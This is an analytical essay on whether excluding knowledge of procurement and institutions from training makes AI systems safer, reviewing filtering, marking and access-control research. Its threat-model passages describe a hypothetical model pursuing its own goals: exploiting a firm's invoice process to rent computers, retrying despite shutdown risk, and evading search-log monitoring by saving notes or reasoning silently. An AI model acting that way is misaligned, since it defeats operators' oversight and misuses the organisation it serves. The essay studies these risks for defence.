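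Similarly, in the protein study, the larger filtered models lost more of their ability to predict how well a mutated virus functions than to predict how stable its proteins are. Stability matters in every protein, so a model can probably learn a good deal about it from the proteins left in the training data. Further training on laboratory results for only non-viral proteins also restored some of the lost ability on viral proteins, but the unfiltered model still performed better after the same training.

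When a task lets a model run commands, read the error messages and try again, the model can learn some of what it did not learn in training. The closed-book biology questions did not allow this.

The finding that filtering affects larger models more may therefore not hold for every kind of task. Rathi and Radford measured how well models predict medical text and answer medical questions, which depends heavily on specific facts. A frontier model might lack many facts about a subject and still complete most tasks in it. None of the filtered models in these experiments was close to the frontier, so the results don't show whether that is true.

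Procurement seems to need both facts and skills. A model that can plan the manufacture of a turbine cannot deduce which form the firm uses for purchases above $50,000, and will get this wrong without the manual. But it can already put steps in order, check a document against a specification and keep track of what is late. These skills are also useful for buying things, and excluding texts on procurement from training would not remove them.

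### Marking the material instead

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, argue against removing dangerous knowledge, because a model refuses dangerous requests more accurately if it knows what it is refusing. They train an existing model further on hazardous text, with a special marker in front of the hazardous sentences. They then teach the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and to refuse them when it is absent. The company that runs the model never inserts the marker, so ordinary users get refusals.

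In a model of 14 billion weights, this reduced accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 79.2% to 17.9%, and the model kept 93% of its score on biology, virology and non-technical subjects. Training it only to refuse reduced WMDP-Bio accuracy to 1.9%, but the model then refused so many harmless questions that it kept only 60% of its score on those subjects. In a further experiment, models that retained more of the hazardous knowledge tended to be better at refusing only hazardous questions, with a moderate correlation of 0.54 across 24 training runs.

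By contrast, Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did, so a model may need to know very little about a subject to recognise it. Lee and colleagues did not compare their method with a model trained from scratch on filtered data, and the two studies used different subjects and very different models.

A more basic drawback of marking for a domain-restricted system is that the knowledge stays in the weights. Marking is designed for a company that keeps its weights secret and wants to stop outsiders from extracting knowledge. Exclusion is meant for cases where a model's trained habit of refusing fails. If the turbine model started to pursue its own goals, it would still have everything it had learned about procurement, and only that habit would keep it from using that knowledge.

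### From biology to institutions

These experiments removed medicine, weapons science and parts of biology, but none removed knowledge of how companies, markets or public bodies work. Any conclusion about institutions is therefore drawn by analogy from these subjects.

Earlier researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into bad behavior. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. Some knowledge of institutions is precise, such as the notice period in a procurement statute, but much of it is more general. For example, the idea that a busy manager will approve anything marked urgent turns up in novels, news stories and complaints about work.

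A word list would also be much less selective. The biology filter used technical terms that seldom appear in ordinary text, and it still caught more than 8% of documents. "Order", "supplier", "contract" and "approval" are common in many kinds of text, including engineering reports, so the classifier, or a filter that works token by token, would have to do nearly all the sorting.

Developers would also need labelled examples to train that classifier and a test to check the result. For biology, O'Brien and colleagues could use the WMDP collection, which cost over $200,000 to produce along with its companion datasets and tests. A comparable collection for institutions would have to cover company law, purchasing, banking and public administration, as well as the informal knowledge that experienced staff rarely write down.

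The open-book result probably carries over to institutions more easily than the filtering results do. A model that can answer simple questions from a biology abstract on a subject it never learned can probably also find the spending limit in a purchasing manual, since the abstract is written for specialists and the manual is written partly for new staff. None of these researchers tested whether a filtered model could then handle a whole purchase, from the first quotation to the final payment.

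## What the friction is worth to safety: the arguments

Nobody has tested a filtered model on a whole purchase, so people who disagree about exclusion argue from the results of simpler tests. They disagree most about search. Critics think exclusion has failed if a model can look up what its developers left out of the training data, while defenders think exclusion still makes some kinds of harm less likely.

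### Putting the knowledge back

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that removing knowledge from a model achieves little if someone can put it back through the prompt. They call putting it back ununlearning, and apply the argument even to knowledge the model never learned.

In their example, a model knows that an animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, that a big striped cat is a tiger, and that a big striped animal that gallops is a zebra. The developers remove "tiger" but leave "big" and "striped", which the model needs to recognise zebras. A user can then restore "tiger" with one sentence, by telling the model that a tiger is a big striped cat. The developers could prevent this by removing "striped" as well, but then the model would no longer recognise zebras.

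The turbine model is in a similar position. A purchase order consists mostly of a specification, a quantity and a delivery date, all of which the model needs to plan manufacture. A short guide could explain the rest.

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also have to filter a model's inputs and outputs at runtime. They expect this filtering to be imperfect too, because whether a request is harmful often depends on its context.

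The best reply to *UnUnlearning* is that its example, a tiger, is unusually easy to define. The paper reports no experiment, and it assumes that a model with the right prompt will do about as well as one that learned the material in training. This is doubtful for a legal code or a purchasing manual. Models failed most CL-bench tasks even with all the rules in the prompt, and they followed long chains of facts much better when they also had the facts in their weights. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested two small open models that read a web page before answering harmful requests. The answers were more harmful when the model already knew more about the subject.

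Shumailov and colleagues also assume a user who has the missing knowledge and wants to supply it, but a system acting on its own has no such user. They judge exclusion by whether it makes the forbidden act impossible, but a developer who only wants to make the act less likely can accept a safeguard that sometimes fails.

### One layer among several

O'Brien and colleagues defend exclusion as one safeguard among several. Their best evidence concerns people who download a model and retrain it. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle for an attacker may be collecting enough good text to train on. Collecting it would be much easier for procurement, because any law library has plenty.

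They are less worried about search, since a person could use the same search tool without the model. But finding a page is only part of the work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets of tasks that both groups attempted. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them.

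So a model can add a great deal to what a person could do with a search engine, at least for work at a computer. The study doesn't show how much a filtered model would add, because the models in it had learned biology in training. Some of the advantage must have come from that knowledge and some from general skill at reasoning and explaining.

### Opening the knowledge to some users

A filtered model can also be more useful if it can use what it reads. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its weights private could put sensitive knowledge in a database and let the model search it only when working for trusted users. At the turbine firm, the model could read the purchasing manual and the supplier list in a buyer's session but not in a design engineer's.

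Restricting access to a database works only if the knowledge isn't available elsewhere. A firm can restrict access to its supplier list, but contract law is on the open web, so the firm would have to restrict web access as well. A trustworthy user also doesn't guarantee a trustworthy system. If the model had goals of its own, it could read the database whenever an honest buyer opened a session.

Other methods keep the knowledge in the model and control when it can be used. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) describes models that need a password in the prompt, and others that load separate sets of extra weights for different subjects. In Lee and colleagues' marking method, the company's server inserts the marker at the start of the model's reply, and the model refuses users who paste it into their own prompt. Rathi and Radford suggest offering a filtered model to the public and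 a full version to trusted users. They think the developer could make the full version fairly cheaply by training the filtered model on the missing material.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) put knowledge of each sensitive subject in a removable part of the model. Each layer has a large core block and a small extra block for each subject. During training, the core and the virology block both process virology text, but the virology block learns from every batch of it, while the core learns from only some. Most virology-specific knowledge therefore ends up in the virology block, and deleting that block removes it.

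They tested this on a model of 800 million weights with blocks for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Deleting a block worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data. The method also needed only one training run, while filtering would have needed five, one for each combination of subjects they wanted to offer.

The method did better than filtering when half the training text had no subject label. The filtered models predicted text on the excluded subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 85% of its training, while the models with removable blocks did only as well as one after 60%. Roland and colleagues suspect that once a block has specialised in a subject, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject.

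This could help with text about procurement, which is hard to label. A developer could train a procurement block to absorb the passages a classifier missed, then delete the block before anyone used the model. But Roland and colleagues measured how well models predict text, not whether they can complete tasks, and they warn that heavily overlapping abilities may be impossible to separate by any method.

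### Misuse, independent action and accidents

A system can use knowledge missing from its weights only if someone notices that the knowledge would be useful, finds a text that contains it and applies that text to the case. Who has to do this depends on the threat.

Suppose a dishonest buyer wants the turbine model to draft orders to a shell company. The buyer already knows what the orders are for and can attach the purchasing manual, so the model only has to apply it. Excluding purchasing knowledge from training therefore offers little protection. Exclusion would offer more if the person couldn't recognise the right text to attach, as might be the case for a novice in biology.

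Suppose instead that the model has developed a goal of its own and would benefit from renting more computers. It would have to work out for itself that the firm's purchasing process could supply them. It would quickly learn the basic terms by searching for how companies buy things. It would have more trouble finding a weakness it had no reason to suspect, such as the firm paying small invoices without checking them.

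Rathi and Radford found signs of both kinds of difficulty in their filtered models. They could tell medical text from other text using a filtered model's internal signals almost as well as with an unfiltered model's. They had more trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A turbine model might similarly identify a page as being about purchasing but fail to pick out the part that mattered. The filtered models also repeated medical words from their prompts but almost always used them wrongly. One described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. These models had at most 1.8 billion weights, so a frontier model would probably do much better.

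Accidents are different because ignorance can cause them. Suppose the firm asks the model to order castings from abroad, and an export rule forbids sending the blade drawings to that country. A model that had learned trade law might stop and ask. The turbine model would look for the rule only if it suspected that one existed, so here the friction makes harm more likely.

Excluding knowledge could still limit the damage from some accidents, as Kumar and Garrabrant argued about knowledge of people. For example, a model that cannot work out how to place an order cannot place a disastrous one. But if the firm uses the model for purchasing, the missing knowledge will cause mistakes in ordinary work.

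### Multiplying the chances

A simple formula helps to compare these cases:

chance of success = access × noticing × finding × applying

Access is the chance that the system can reach a source that contains the knowledge. Each later factor is the chance of completing that step if the earlier steps succeeded. The numbers below are invented.

Suppose the turbine model has web access and is acting on its own. It has a 0.5 chance of noticing that a piece of purchasing knowledge would help, a 0.9 chance of then finding it, and a 0.8 chance of applying it correctly. Its chance of success is

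1 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36

A model with the knowledge in its weights doesn't have to look for anything and is a little better at applying it, so suppose its chance of success is 0.9. Excluding the knowledge from training then cuts the risk by 60%, from 0.9 to 0.36. If a dishonest buyer notices that the knowledge is needed and finds it for the turbine model, the model's chance rises to 0.8, and exclusion cuts the risk by only 11%. For the export rule, success means obeying the rule, so exclusion raises the chance of breaking it from 0.10 to 0.64.

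Repeated tries change the result for a system acting on its own. If each try is independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.36)¹⁰ ≈ 0.99

A model with the knowledge in its weights has a chance of nearly 1, so excluding that knowledge has made almost no difference. With only five tries, the turbine model has a chance of 0.89, about the same as the other model has with one.

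But the tries probably aren't independent. A model that doesn't suspect a weakness in the invoice system on Monday may not suspect it on Tuesday either. If the model either notices on the first try or never does, its chance can't rise above 0.5, no matter how often it tries. Current models also tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly, as Claude Opus 5.5 did on long programming projects.

A failed try may also alert someone. If each failure has a one-in-five chance of getting the system shut down, the turbine model has a 0.74 chance of succeeding within ten tries, compared with 0.98 for a model with the knowledge in its weights.

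| Situation | Knowledge left out of training | Knowledge in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| System acts alone, one try | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| System acts alone, ten independent tries | 0.99 | nearly 1 |
| Ten tries, but it notices at once or never | 0.50 | nearly 1 |
| Ten tries, with a one-in-five risk of shutdown after each failure | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| A person supplies the text, one try | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Nobody supplies the text and the system cannot search | 0 | 0.90 |

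A failed attempt can also make later ones more likely to succeed. If the foundry rejects an order because it has no approval number, the model learns from the reply what to look for next. Exclusion therefore protects less when mistakes have milder consequences for the system, and least when it can practise without any.

The zero in the last row is too low for a capable model, which might work out some rules without reading them. Still, access is the factor operators can control most directly, because they can block access to a database in seconds but can't easily remove knowledge from a model's weights.

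### What reading leaves behind

Looking things up at runtime also leaves a record. A search tool can log every query and every document it returns, and the operator can block a request or ask a person to approve it. If the turbine model searches for who may sign large purchase orders while it is supposed to be calculating stresses, someone can ask why. The model can use knowledge in its weights at any step without leaving such a record.

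Rathi and Radford concede that an advanced model might learn an excluded subject from a few examples that a search tool provides. But they expect it to need much more written reasoning than a model that already knew the subject, which would give monitoring software more text to examine.

The value of the record depends on what else the system does. Suppose a firm runs 10,000 design sessions a day and the model looks up purchasing rules in five of them. A person can check all five. If the purchasing department uses the same model in another 2,000 sessions, one suspicious search will be much harder to spot. The model might also read the rules for a legitimate order in March, save notes, and misuse them in June without another search.

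Written reasoning can also be incomplete. In the ImplicitHop tests, models could combine three facts from their context without writing out any steps. Shumailov and colleagues point out that a malicious user can learn from a refusal which information is valuable. Similarly, a system whose search is blocked could infer that it was looking in the right place.

These problems are smallest when the system has no legitimate reason to read about the excluded subject. A firm that uses the turbine model only for design can limit it to engineering sources and investigate every attempt to reach anything else.

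### Obstacles that shrink

Reading the documents for an order already costs a few cents, and prices are falling fast. Cheaper computing lets a system search more widely, check its work more often and make more tries. More capable models should also be better at noticing what they don't know and applying what they read. If the probability of noticing rose to 0.9, finding to 0.95 and applying to 0.9, the turbine model's chance of success in one try would be 0.77. If the chance for a model with the knowledge in its weights also rose, to 0.95, excluding that knowledge from training would cut the risk by only 19%, down from 60%.

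The filtering experiments so far seem to suggest the opposite, since filtering out training data had more effect on larger models. But those tests mostly measured what a model knew without looking anything up. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse once models are capable enough to learn a subject from a few examples that get past the filter or appear in a search.

Falling prices weaken only some of the obstacles. Cheaper computing won't give a system access to a private database, and it won't help the system find a rule if nothing prompts it to look. Cost was always the weakest part of the friction. Restricted access and the difficulty of noticing that a rule exists depend more on how the operator sets up the system, so they are likely to last longer.

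### Statutes, habits and local rules

Public knowledge about institutions, such as company law, is easy to look up, and much of it is written for beginners. A beginner's guide to procurement, for example, can also help a model notice what it doesn't know, by listing things a beginner wouldn't think to ask about. In biology, by contrast, the most dangerous details may be unpublished or scattered through papers that only a specialist can follow. So the same model probably faces less friction in contract law than in the biology that O'Brien and colleagues filtered.

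A firm's own rules are different because an ordinary model has probably never seen the turbine firm's spending limits or supplier list in training and has to look them up, just as the turbine model does. Exclusion can matter here only indirectly, because a model that already understands purchasing will know what to look for and how to interpret what it finds.

Some of the most useful knowledge about institutions is tacit, such as which managers approve anything marked urgent or how a false invoice differs from a clumsy one. A search is unlikely to find a clear account of it, so excluding it from training could add the most friction. It is also the hardest knowledge to exclude, because traces of it appear in all kinds of text. Developers can filter out a procurement statute far more easily, but doing so would add less friction because a system can easily look the statute up.

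General skills raise a similar problem. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing the weights of a model that the company says rivals top US models on coding. Such a model may still be good at hacking, because hacking relies mostly on ordinary programming. Likewise, a turbine model's skill at planning and checking documents would remain useful for purchasing.

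### The price of leaving knowledge out

Excluding knowledge from training also makes a model less useful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes filtering as effective against some unwanted capabilities but lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to the quality of the training data as difficulties. O'Brien and colleagues caution that removing 8–9% of documents may have had effects that standard tests miss. Rathi and Radford's filtered models did slightly worse at biology, the subject closest to the medicine they had removed. When they filtered more aggressively, performance fell in every area.

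The loss would probably be larger for institutions, because engineering depends on them in many places. A turbine designer has to know which alloys suppliers can deliver, what an inspector will accept and how a warranty affects the choice of coating. A model that lacks this background may design a blade that performs very well but that nobody can buy or certify. Better classifiers could keep more of the useful text, and O'Brien and colleagues regard improving them as a solvable engineering problem. But a passage about why an inspector rejected a batch may help with both design and deceiving inspectors, and a better classifier cannot separate the two uses.

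Leaving knowledge out of training makes a model less useful, which can also undo the protection. If a firm needs help with purchasing and its model knows nothing about the subject, the staff will attach manuals, connect the supplier database and turn on web search. They may also switch to an unrestricted competing model. A firm that wants only blade designs loses less from the exclusion, so it has less reason to do any of this and can more easily keep the model away from the missing documents.
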